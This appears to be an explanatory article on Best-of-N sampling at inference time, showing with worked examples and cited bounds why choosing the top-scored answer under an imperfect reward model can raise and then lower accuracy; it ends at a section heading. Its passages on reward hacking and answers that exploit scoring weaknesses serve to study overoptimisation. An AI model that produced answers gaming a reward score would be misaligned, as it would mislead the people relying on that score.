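# Whether more samples at inference time keep improving a language model's answers when the reward signal is imperfect

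## Sampling many answers and choosing one with an imperfect score

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model runs N times on the same prompt, a scoring program grades each answer, and the system returns the one with the highest grade. The method works because the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or pieces of words at each step and draws one at random, so two runs on the same prompt usually differ, and one may be right where the other is wrong.

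Drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one is good. Whether the system returns a good one depends on the score, which for most tasks only approximates what people care about. Under Best-of-N, quality can rise and then fall as N grows. Researchers have proposed several other ways of choosing among the candidates to avoid this.

The base model is the model that generates the candidates. It may already be heavily fine-tuned, although elsewhere the phrase often means a model fresh from pretraining. The sample budget, N, is the number of candidates generated, and the selection rule is the procedure that picks one of them. Best-of-N and majority voting over the final answers are both selection rules. The samples are independent, meaning that the model generates each one from the prompt alone.

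### Parallel samples and longer reasoning

Sampling in parallel is one form of test-time compute, the extra computation a system uses on a query after training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, distinguishes it from deliberation, in which the model makes a single attempt but reasons at greater length. Extra compute can affect the two very differently. A longer chain of reasoning can build on its earlier steps, whereas independent samples cannot build on one another. But a single chain can also fall into what *A Survey on Parallel Reasoning* (2025) calls a "prefix trap", where the model commits early to a bad approach and never recovers. Parallel sampling spreads that risk across several attempts, but the system then needs a way to choose between them.

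*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes methods that a model learns in training, such as using a long chain of reasoning, from methods that developers apply from outside, such as voting. The gain from a longer chain depends largely on what the model learned, while the gain from more samples depends on the selection rule and any score it uses.

Commercial systems offer both longer reasoning and parallel sampling, sometimes as separate controls. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models describes an "effort" setting for how much the model reasons and an independent "pro" mode that puts more model work behind one answer. The guide does not describe pro mode as parallel sampling. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an earlier product, GPT-5.5 Pro, as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. It does not specify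 whether the parallel work is turned into one answer by a score, a vote, or a further run of the model that reads all the attempts and writes a new one. Google's Deep Think mode also explores several hypotheses at once, according to Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*.

*Improve model accuracy with inference-time scaling*, from the software company Red Hat, documents the ITS Hub library, which has a model generate several candidate outputs and applies a selection strategy to return the best. The library works with any model available through an OpenAI-compatible interface and does not change the model's weights.

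### When the checker never errs

Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, that each draw is right with probability p, and that a checker recognises right answers without fail. The system then fails only if all N draws are wrong. One draw is wrong with probability 1 - p, and N independent draws are all wrong with probability (1 - p)^N. So the chance of success is

1 - (1 - p)^N

If each draw succeeds with probability p = 0.1, the chance that at least one draw succeeds is 10% with one draw, 65% with ten and 99.5% with fifty. Adding one more draw to N raises this chance by p(1 - p)^N. The gain is never negative, so the chance never falls as N grows, but the gain shrinks quickly. If p is zero, the chance stays at zero for any number of draws.

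The formula holds for a single prompt but not for an average over many prompts, and the difference can be large. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software without its source code. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. With p = 0.559 and N = 4, the formula predicts about 96%. If the attempts were independent, the shortfall means that p varied widely between tasks. More attempts help little on tasks the model nearly always solves, and they help little on tasks it almost never solves unless N is very large.

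Computer-checked proofs come close to this ideal. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small trusted program called the kernel checks each proof against the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem holds under its stated assumptions and axioms (*Maestro*, 2026). The first phase of *VERITAS* (2026), a proof-search system, matches the textbook setting almost exactly: it samples N whole proofs, and Lean accepts or rejects each one. Bad proofs use compute but do no other harm, because the kernel rejects them.

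Even so, the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement. If someone translated the original problem into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof proves the wrong theorem, and an extra axiom could assume what was to be proved. The proving system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) therefore runs a separate final check that lists the axioms each finished proof uses, independently of the Lean server that the agents consult during the search. This precaution seems sensible for a system whose hardest proofs took more than 300 sub-agents in a single run.

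Even with a good checker, the gains from more samples slow down. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) covers tasks where a verifier scores every attempt and only the best one counts, such as writing the fastest program. The benefit of adding independent agents flattened quickly, while groups of ten cooperating agents, run in parallel, kept improving. This kind of flattening comes from a limit on what independent samples can find, whereas an actual decline in performance requires errors in the score.

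### Where imperfect scores come from

Most questions have no kernel that can check their answers. For chat answers, the usual substitute is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a model to score answers by predicting which one people would prefer. The scores reflect any flaws in the comparisons, such as a bias toward long or confident answers, as well as the model's own errors. For code, the usual substitute is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A program that fails only on untested inputs will therefore pass.

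Language models can also judge the answers. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) surveys several methods, including tournaments in which a model compares answers two at a time, tests that a model writes itself, and filters based on a model's own confidence. The competitive-programming system in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) uses one model to both write and judge solutions. It runs N parallel threads, and in each thread the model writes a solution and then judges it V separate times. If all V verdicts are favourable, the thread stops. Otherwise the model revises its solution using one unfavourable verdict, picked at random. The system also uses the verdicts to rank solutions across threads. This requires no outside checker, but if the model misreads the problem, the error could affect both the solution and the verdicts.

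All of these scores can be accurate on typical answers and badly wrong on rare ones. One reason is that developers commonly fit a reward model to the base model's answers, few of which are unusual. Rare mistakes also barely affect measures of average error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), the source of much of the terminology here, uses the squared difference between score and true quality, averaged over the base model's answers.

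Suppose a score between 0 and 1 is exactly right except on one kind of answer, which is worthless but scores a perfect 1, and the base model produces such an answer once in a thousand draws. The score's average squared error is only 0.001, and someone who checked it on a hundred sampled answers would miss the flaw about nine times in ten. But a system that draws a thousand candidates will get at least one of these worthless answers, with its perfect score, 63% of the time.

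### Terms and notation

Huang and colleagues treat one prompt at a time. Fix a prompt, let y stand for a possible answer, and use "policy" for anything that assigns probabilities to answers, whether it is a model or a model plus a selection rule. The definitions, in simplified notation, are these:

- The base model gives answer y the probability b(y) on a single draw.
- True quality, q(y), is what the score is meant to measure. It might be 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a faulty one. The selection rule sees only the score, r(y).
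- The selection rule returns answer y with probability s(y), counting both the luck of the draws and any randomness in the rule itself.
- The density ratio, s(y) / b(y), is how many times likelier an answer is under the selection rule than under the base model.
- Regret is Q(c) - Q(s), where c is a comparison policy and Q is the average true quality of the answers that a policy returns.
- Coverage, in the theoretical work, is C = the average of c(y) / b(y) over answers y drawn from the comparison policy c.
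- Coverage, in work on repeated sampling, is the chance that at least one of N answers is correct, which for one prompt is 1 - (1 - p)^N.

The density ratio cannot exceed N. A rule that returns one of N draws can return an answer y only if y is among them, and the probability of that is at most N times b(y). Increasing N lets the rule favour good answers more strongly, but it also lets the rule favour, to the same extent, answers that score well without being good.

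Regret depends on the comparison policy. A rule that is correct 70% of the time has a regret of 0.3 against a policy that is always correct and -0.1 against one that is correct 60% of the time. A low bound on regret is therefore impressive only if the comparison policy is good.

Using "coverage" for both quantities is unfortunate because a high chance of at least one correct answer is good, while a high C is bad, since it means that the base model rarely produces what the better policy would return. The two are connected in the simple case where the comparison policy returns only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model produces them. If the base model is correct with probability p, each correct answer is 1/p times as likely under the comparison policy, so C = 1/p. A base model that is correct in 1% of samples therefore has C = 100, and 100 samples give a 63% chance of at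 least one correct answer.

### Three meanings of "monotonic"

Papers often call a method "monotonic in N", meaning roughly that more samples do not hurt, but they use the term for three different claims.

The claim that more samples never make results worse can describe a measured curve, in which the method is run on a benchmark at N = 1, 2, 4 and so on, and no result is lower than the one before. This is evidence about one model, one score and one set of questions, up to the largest N tested. Results might start to fall just beyond that N, and chance alone can produce or hide a small dip.

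It can also mean that the average over prompts never falls, even with unlimited data to measure it, though individual prompts may still get worse. If nine prompts go from a 50% to a 60% chance of a correct answer while a tenth drops from 90% to 20%, the average rises from 54% to 56%. Huang and colleagues point out that the number of samples at which Best-of-N starts to do harm may be impossible to know in practice, especially for each prompt separately.

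Or it can mean that a guaranteed lower bound never falls. Huang and colleagues call a method with this property "scaling-monotonic", and they prove that their own selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism, has it. If the rule's caution setting is fixed, a single lower bound on expected true quality holds for every sufficiently large N. Actual performance can start above that bound and fall towards it. For example, a method with a lower bound of 60% might score 75% at N = 50 and 65% at N = 1,000 without breaking its guarantee. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* acknowledges this in a footnote, but its plain-language summary claims that adding compute "never hurts quality", which the theorem does not prove.

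With a perfect checker, these distinctions hardly matter. The chance of success never falls on any prompt as N grows, so the average cannot fall either, and the success rate at any given N is a minimum for every larger N. With an imperfect score, some of the three claims can hold while others fail, and a guaranteed minimum is of little use if it is low. For example, a rule that ignores the score and returns the first draw never does worse as N grows, but it never improves on the base model.

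## Why picking the top-scored answer helps at first and then hurts

A small invented example is enough to make Best-of-N rise and then fall. On some prompt, the base model gives three kinds of answer:

- 69% of its answers are wrong and score 0.2.
- 30% are right and score 0.7.
- 1% are wrong but score 1.0. These are decoys.

A common test of a reward model is how often it scores a right answer above a wrong one. The score here passes easily, ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one 98.6% of the time, because only one wrong answer in 70 is a decoy.

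Best-of-N returns a right answer if the N draws include at least one right answer and no decoy. The chance of drawing no decoy is 0.99^N. That includes the cases where every draw is an ordinary wrong answer, which have probability 0.69^N, so the chance of success is

0.99^N - 0.69^N

| Sample budget N | Chance that the returned answer is right | Average score of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|
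| 1 | 30% | 0.36 |
| 8 | 87% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.72 |
| 64 | 53% | 0.84 |
| 120 | 30% | 0.91 |
| 256 | 8% | 0.98 |

Success peaks at N = 10. By N = 120 it has fallen back to the level of a single sample, and it then continues towards zero. The average score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the score would see steady progress.

An extra draw helps if it is right and every earlier draw was an ordinary wrong answer. It hurts if it is a decoy and the system would otherwise have picked a right answer. After nine draws, the next one has a 1.1% chance of helping and a 0.9% chance of hurting. After ten, the chance of helping falls to 0.7%, while the chance of hurting is still 0.9%. The chance of helping shrinks quickly because the system usually has a right answer already, but each new draw is as likely as ever to be a decoy.

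### The first measurements

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found this pattern on GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. They fine-tuned a language model to write solutions and sampled 100 for each training problem. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time the system returned the solution that the verifier scored highest. With models of 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then fell as it increased further.

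Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Their training method may have contributed. It labeled a solution correct whenever its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was faulty, and training used only 100 solutions per problem, which would include few of the rare ones that turn up among thousands. They also found that a vote among the top-ranked solutions did better than taking the first. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

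Measuring the whole curve with human judges would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran Best-of-N with each proxy and graded the returned answers with the gold model. This design treats any errors in the gold model's scores as correct.

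OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains how to estimate the true quality of the top-scored answer for different values of N without drawing fresh samples for each one. A large pool of samples contains many possible subsets of size N, and the sample with the i-th lowest score has the highest score in (i - 1 choose N - 1) of them. Averaging the samples' true quality, weighted by these counts, gives the average true quality of the top-scored answer over all the subsets.

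To measure how hard a method selects, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. This is the average, over the answers that the selection rule returns, of the logarithm of the density ratio. For Best-of-N they calculated it as

log N - (N - 1)/N

Measured in nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), the divergence is 0 at N = 1, about 6 at N = 1,000 and about 10 at N = 60,000. Best-of-N therefore needs a very large number of samples to move far from the base model.

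The formula is exact only if every individual answer has negligible probability and no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that in general it is an upper bound. In the decoy example, the most extreme outcome is that Best-of-N returns a decoy every time. Decoys make up 1% of the base model's answers, so the divergence can never exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. At N = 10 the formula gives 1.40 nats, but the true figure is 1.08 if the system breaks ties at random.

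Gao and colleagues found that one simple curve fitted the gold scores well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality over the base model is

d(α - βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. α describes how quickly quality improves at the start, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the gain falls to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions on a run up to N = 60,000.

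The fall it describes is much gentler than the one in the decoy example. Quality returns to its starting level when divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If the peak came at N = 100, quality would not return to its starting level until about 5 million samples. That figure extrapolates far beyond the tested range, but it explains why an average curve can look almost flat long after its peak.

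Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. Training the proxies on more data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A base model with 6 billion parameters gained less from Best-of-N than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

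Ordinary noise in the scores cannot explain the fall. Suppose that the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true quality:

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

The fraction is always positive, so with this kind of score, picking the best of more samples keeps improving quality, though by less than the score rises. Quality falls only if the score has another kind of error, such as heavy-tailed noise or bad answers concentrated at the very top of the ranking.

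### Whether stronger reward models remove the fall

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so inaccurate scores do no harm if they rank the answers correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that adds the same constant to every answer's true quality. This score ranks the answers perfectly, so more samples cannot cause a systematic decline in quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for Best-of-N. A perfect ranking therefore prevents the decline, but real reward models only approximate one.

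*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats Best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one sample to two helps if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With very many samples, the result depends only on whether right or wrong answers score higher at the extreme top. Either condition can hold without the other, so four outcomes are possible: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a recovery, and steady decline. In the decoy example, a random right answer outscores a random wrong one 98.6% of the time, but with very many samples the top-scored answer is wrong.

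If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions, the group with the wider spread eventually wins, whatever the averages. A rise followed by a fall then occurs when right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

N* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

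where spread means standard deviation. This is a rough crossover point, not the exact peak. Suppose that the spreads differ by half a point. If right answers score one point higher on average, the crossover comes at about 7 samples, and if they score two points higher, it comes at about 3,000. A reward model that separates right from wrong answers more widely can therefore postpone the fall enormously without removing it. To remove it under these assumptions, the reward model must also stop wrong answers from varying more than right ones.

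Yano and colleagues tested this on six recent reward models and 2,878 pairs of a problem and a base model, each with a pool of 10,000 answers. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Right answers had a higher average score than wrong ones in 89% of cases, and in 71% their scores were also less spread out. Accuracy rises and then falls with more samples when both conditions hold.

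For the four reward models with full tabulated results, average accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 samples. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3, it rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192. But among the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy with the same model stayed near 16% up to a few hundred samples and then dropped to 5%.

That group was certain to show some drop, because it is defined by reward hacking. The last points are also based on very little data. At N = 8,192, more than half of the simulated draws contain the pool's top-scoring answer, so the result for each problem depends heavily on whether that one answer is right. Even so, the comparison shows that the average can rise while extra samples do serious damage on some problems. Yano and colleagues used their crossover formula to build a stopping rule that needs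 scores but no labels. The rule reduced the drop to 9% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

In other recent results, too, stronger reward models seem to delay the decline rather than prevent it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that accuracy kept improving with N for every model in the series on five tasks, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter version on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In one set of comparisons in *Whether or Where?* (2026), accuracy appears to peak at 24 samples with a 1-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, at 160 with a 3-billion-parameter one, and at 256 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Weak reward models can still do net harm. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with 8,192 samples, Best-of-N with the smallest of four reward models did worse than the base model on GSM8K.

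Larger reward models are not always more robust. *HARVE* (2026) describes a test of eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one is good and the other exploits a weakness in scoring. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of exploit. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, but every model did poorly on at least one type. One 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of the "hedge stripping" pairs. Best-of-N can return only answers that the base model produces, and these rates do not measure how often a base model would produce answers that exploit the scoring by chance.

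More training data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gain at any N up to 8,192. The best gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This value is 3.2 at 30,000 comparisons, 3.6 at 300,000 and 3.9 at 3 million, so each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before.

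For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99% of the variation in peak gains, compared with 80% for growth in line with √M. Growth in line with log M fitted almost as well as this form, so there is little evidence for the square root in that case. The pattern also held with noisy labels, a third of which disagreed with the gold model's ranking.

Aouad and colleagues support the pattern with a theorem. In a simplified model where true quality follows a normal distribution, the gain cannot exceed

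σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second quantity, stronger selection cannot raise this ceiling, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to guide it. For Best-of-N, K is roughly log N, so the useful number of samples grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

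The base model also affects the shape of the curve. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) compares a strong and a weak generator of maths solutions. The strong generator's accuracy levelled off at a small N under every selection method tested, while the weak one's kept rising because small batches often contained no right answer. *Whether or Where?* tested a reward model called Eurus on a set of programming tasks. Between the peak and N = 32, accuracy fell by 1 percentage point on answers from Llama 3 8B and by 18 points on answers from Claude 3 Haiku. An N that is safe for one base model may therefore be harmful for another, even with the same reward model.

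### A bound on the loss

The experiments describe particular models. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the regret of Best-of-N that needs only two facts about a prompt. One is the coverage C of the comparison policy c. The other is ε, the square root of the score's average squared error. If scores and true quality lie between 0 and 1 and N is sufficiently larger than C, the regret is at most about

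C/N + √N × ε

This leaves out constants and a logarithm. More samples shrink the first term because they are more likely to include an answer as good as the comparison policy's. They increase the second term because the rule has more chances to pick an answer that the score overrates.

To see where the terms come from, let R be the average score of the answers that a policy returns, just as Q is their average true quality. For a selection rule s, the regret splits into three gaps:

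Q(c) - Q(s) = [Q(c) - R(c)] + [R(c) - R(s)] + [R(s) - Q(s)]

The last gap is the amount by which the score overrates the answers that Best-of-N returns. Let e(y) be the size of the score's error on answer y. The gap is at most the average of e(y) over the returned answers, which is

Σ s(y) e(y) = Σ b(y) × [s(y)/b(y)] × e(y)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. Applied to averages over the base model's answers, it gives

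Σ s(y) e(y) ≤ √( Σ b(y) [s(y)/b(y)]² ) × √( Σ b(y) e(y)² )

The second square root is ε. The sum inside the first square root equals Σ s(y) × [s(y)/b(y)], the average density ratio of the returned answers. No density ratio under Best-of-N exceeds N, so the average is also at most N, and the gap is at most √N × ε.

The same argument bounds the first gap, except that the comparison policy's average density ratio is C by definition. That gap is therefore at most √C × ε, which is smaller than √N × ε when N is larger than C.

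The middle gap compares only scores, so errors in the score don't affect it. Given enough draws from the base model, a sampling procedure could approximate the comparison policy by accepting some draws and rejecting others. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring draw, so its average score is at least as high as that of any such procedure using the same draws. The approximation fails when none of the draws is suitable to accept, and the resulting loss in score shrinks roughly like C/N.

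If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 10/N + 0.01√N, ignoring constants and logarithms. It is 0.31 at N = 40, falls to a minimum of about 0.19 at N = 159, and rises to 0.50 at N = 2,500. By N = 10,000 it is 1, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1 on this scale. The best choice of N depends on both C and ε.

The bound can be very loose. In the decoy example, the average squared error is 0.065, so ε is about 0.25. At N = 10, the second term alone is 0.80, while the actual regret against a policy that is always right is 0.12. Most of the error is harmless because it comes from scoring right answers 0.7 instead of 1 and ordinary wrong answers 0.2 instead of 0. Changing those scores to 0.99 and 0 would not change any of Best-of-N's choices, but would cut the average squared error to 0.010 and the second term to 0.32. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that average squared error may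 not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality.

### What tuning N can and cannot achieve

Some loss is unavoidable for any method that works from samples and scores. Huang and colleagues prove that for every such method, and every coverage level C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a problem on which the regret against some comparison policy with coverage no greater than C is at least

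¼ × √C × ε

This is because the score can be wrong about exactly the answers that set the comparison policy apart, and more computation can't detect this error. Huang and colleagues' selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism, does achieve √C × ε, up to constants, with the right setting. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.03, roughly a sixth of the best general bound for Best-of-N.

Two further results show that the difference comes from a weakness in Best-of-N rather than a weak proof. First, for essentially any N, there are problems with modest C on which the regret of Best-of-N grows like √N × ε, up to logarithms. Suppose, for example, that the base model produces a certain poor answer once in N draws, and that its score is too high by √N × ε, just enough to rank it first. This answer contributes (1/N) × N × ε², or ε², to the average squared error. Best-of-N will draw it, and therefore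 return it, 63% of the time. With N = 159 and ε = 0.01, the answer's score is too high by 0.13 and the average loss is 0.08.

As the number of samples grows, the most harmful scoring errors therefore shift from small, fairly common ones to large, rare ones.

Second, for any fixed N, there is a problem with modest C on which the regret is at least on the order of ε^(2/3). If N is too small, the samples don't contain enough information for Best-of-N to compete with the comparison policy, and if N is too large, Best-of-N overfits to the reward model's errors. The best attainable regret is proportional to ε, so making the reward model's error 1,000 times smaller would reduce it 1,000-fold, but would improve the guarantee for Best-of-N only 100-fold. These are worst-case results, and the regret on a particular prompt may be much lower.

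Best-of-N does far better under a stricter condition that Huang and colleagues call uniform coverage. Ordinary coverage averages the density ratio over the comparison policy's answers, whereas uniform coverage takes the largest ratio for any answer. If that largest ratio is U, the bound becomes, again leaving out constants,

exp(-N/U) + √N × ε

The first term now shrinks exponentially as N grows, so sampling can stop much sooner, before the second term grows large. The best N is around U × log(1/ε), which gives a regret close to √U × ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. With U = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is about 46 samples and a bound of about 0.08, instead of 159 samples and 0.19. So when U is close to C, tuned Best-of-N is near-optimal.

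Many benchmarks fit this case. If answers are either right or wrong, and the comparison policy returns only the right ones, in the same relative proportions as the base model, every right answer has the same density ratio, so U = C. In the decoy example, both are 1/0.3, or about 3.3. On right-or-wrong tasks, average quality is also a special case of win rate, which *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses in its bounds on Best-of-N.

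When quality comes in degrees, U can be much larger than C. Suppose a comparison policy behaves almost exactly like the base model, except that once in a thousand times it returns an excellent answer that the base model produces once in a million. The density ratio of that answer is 1,000, so U = 1,000. But the comparison policy returns it so rarely that it adds only 1 to the average ratio, and C is about 2. Huang and colleagues expect such gaps when graders judge a whole proof and not just its final answer. In those cases, even with a well-chosen N, Best-of-N may do much worse than another method could with the same samples and scores.

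## When answers are accepted or rejected by tests and judges

Best-of-N needs a score that can rank the candidates, but many verifiers only accept or reject each one. A program passes or fails its tests, and a language model acting as a judge may answer only yes or no. The usual approach is to return one of the answers that passed. With this method and a fixed verifier, the chance of returning a right answer never falls on any prompt as N grows, but it levels off, often well below 100%.

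### The precision ceiling

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that draws N answers, picks one at random from those that pass, and counts as failing if none do. For a given prompt, let

- p be the chance that a sample is right,
- t be the true acceptance rate, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and
- f be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

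A sample is right and also passes with probability a = pt. It passes, whether right or wrong, with probability s = pt + (1 - p)f. (This s is a single number, unrelated to the policy s(y) of the earlier sections.) The chance of success is

(a/s) × (1 - (1 - s)^N)

The factor on the right is the chance that at least one sample passes. The factor a/s is the verifier's precision, the share of passing answers that are right. The two multiply because the samples are independent, so the number of samples that pass doesn't affect the chance that a particular one of them is right.

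Suppose that p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Then a = 0.27, s = 0.34, and the precision is 79%.

| Sample budget N | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 66% |
| 5 | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| 10 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| No limit | 79% | 21% | 0% |

With a single sample, the verifier lowers the success rate from 30% to 27%, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and the system has no other answer to use. Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues for AI agents to fix. With one attempt per issue, filtering through a language-model judge cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

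The ceiling depends on the prompt as well as the verifier. The odds that a passing answer is right equal the base model's odds of being right multiplied by t/f. With t/f at 9, odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7. On a harder prompt, where the base model is right only 1% of the time, the same verifier has a precision of 8%, so unlimited sampling would return a wrong answer 92% of the time.

Many systems sample one answer at a time and stop at the first that passes. This method has the same ceiling, as *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows in a separate derivation. In the example, such a system calls the model 1/s times on average, or about 2.9, and returns a wrong answer 21% of the time. An agent that must get ten such steps right to complete a task would succeed only about 10% of the time.

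A fixed threshold can improve success in the previous section's decoy example, where the 30% of answers that were right scored 0.7 and only the decoys, 1% of answers, scored higher. Suppose the system accepts every answer scoring at least 0.7 and picks one of them at random. Then a = 0.30 and s = 0.31, so the ceiling is 97%. Success is 94% at N = 10 and 97% at N = 64, compared with 88% and 53% for Best-of-N. The decoys still pass, but they are only one in 31 accepted answers, and random choice doesn't favour them. With a threshold above 0.7, however, only decoys would pass and success would be zero at every N. A developer would need some labelled answers to know where to set the threshold.

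### Why the top-scored answer behaves differently

Iyengar's analysis also covers Best-of-N, which makes the two rules easy to compare. Take a score with a finite number of levels. For each level v, let R(v) be the chance that a sample scores v or less, and let R(v-) be the chance that it scores strictly less. The highest score among N samples is v with probability R(v)^N - R(v-)^N. The chance of success is therefore

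Σ [R(v)^N - R(v-)^N] × (share of answers scoring v that are right)

In the decoy example the shares are 0, 1 and 0, and the sum reduces to 0.99^N - 0.69^N, as before.

As N grows, the weights in this sum shift toward higher scores, and success approaches the share of right answers among those with the highest scores. If that share always increases with score, success keeps rising. If it increases over most of the range but drops near the top, success rises and then falls. Choosing at random among passing answers avoids the fall because it averages over everything above the threshold, whatever the value of N.

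*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate as the threshold falls from a level that no answer passes. Where the curve is steep, lowering the threshold slightly admits a much larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The paper proves that if the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the threshold falls, Best-of-N never gets worse as N grows. When every answer is either right or wrong, overoptimisation on a prompt therefore requires a curve that is not concave.

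The decoy example has such a curve, which starts flat because the decoys pass before anything else, then jumps straight to the top. The area under it is the 98.6% ranking accuracy from the previous section, but for large N only the slope at the start matters. If that slope is m, and no right answers score above every wrong one, the success rate approaches mp/(mp + 1 - p) as N grows, which is zero when m is zero, as it is here.

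 When some right answers score above every wrong one, the curve instead starts with a vertical jump, and success tends to 100%.

Results at small N are therefore weak evidence of results at large N. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any sample budget and any score whose success rate would level off below 100%, two other scores exist that give almost identical results up to that budget, but one eventually falls to a success rate of zero and the other eventually reaches 100%. If decoys were one answer in a million instead of one in a hundred, Best-of-N would look almost perfect at N = 1,000 but would still end at zero. In a milder version from the experiments, Qwen3-1.7B answered GSM8K problems, and a 4-billion-parameter judge and a 32-billion-parameter judge gave the same accuracy at small N, with a clear gap only at larger N. Results with a fixed threshold are easier to predict, because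 a and s determine the whole curve for a prompt, and labelled single samples are enough to estimate both.

For concave curves, Dorner and colleagues prove that retrying until an answer passes is at least as accurate as Best-of-N for the same average number of samples. But they raise the threshold as the budget grows, and the accuracy of both methods then approaches the same limit. Retrying loses its protection against decoys in this case, because that protection comes from keeping the threshold fixed.

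Returning the top-scored attempt sometimes works better than using a threshold. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar found that it beat every fixed threshold tested, by 4.4 percentage points at 16 attempts. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many weak verifiers was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to a judge.

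Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, connect the ceiling to coverage and regret. They compare a selection rule with the best policy whose coverage C stays below a chosen limit. Once the limit exceeds both 1/p and 1/s, that policy is always right, and the regret of retrying until an answer passes is

(1 - p) × (1 - p(t - f)/s)

For the worked example this is 0.7 × (1 - 0.3 × 0.8/0.34), or 21%, exactly the shortfall that the precision ceiling leaves. Loosening the limit further changes nothing. A tighter limit can reduce the regret, but only by making the comparison policy worse, and it doesn't raise the ceiling. With a limit of 2, for example, the best policy is right 76% of the time, and a version of the rule that respects the same limit is right 65% of the time.

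### Incomplete unit tests

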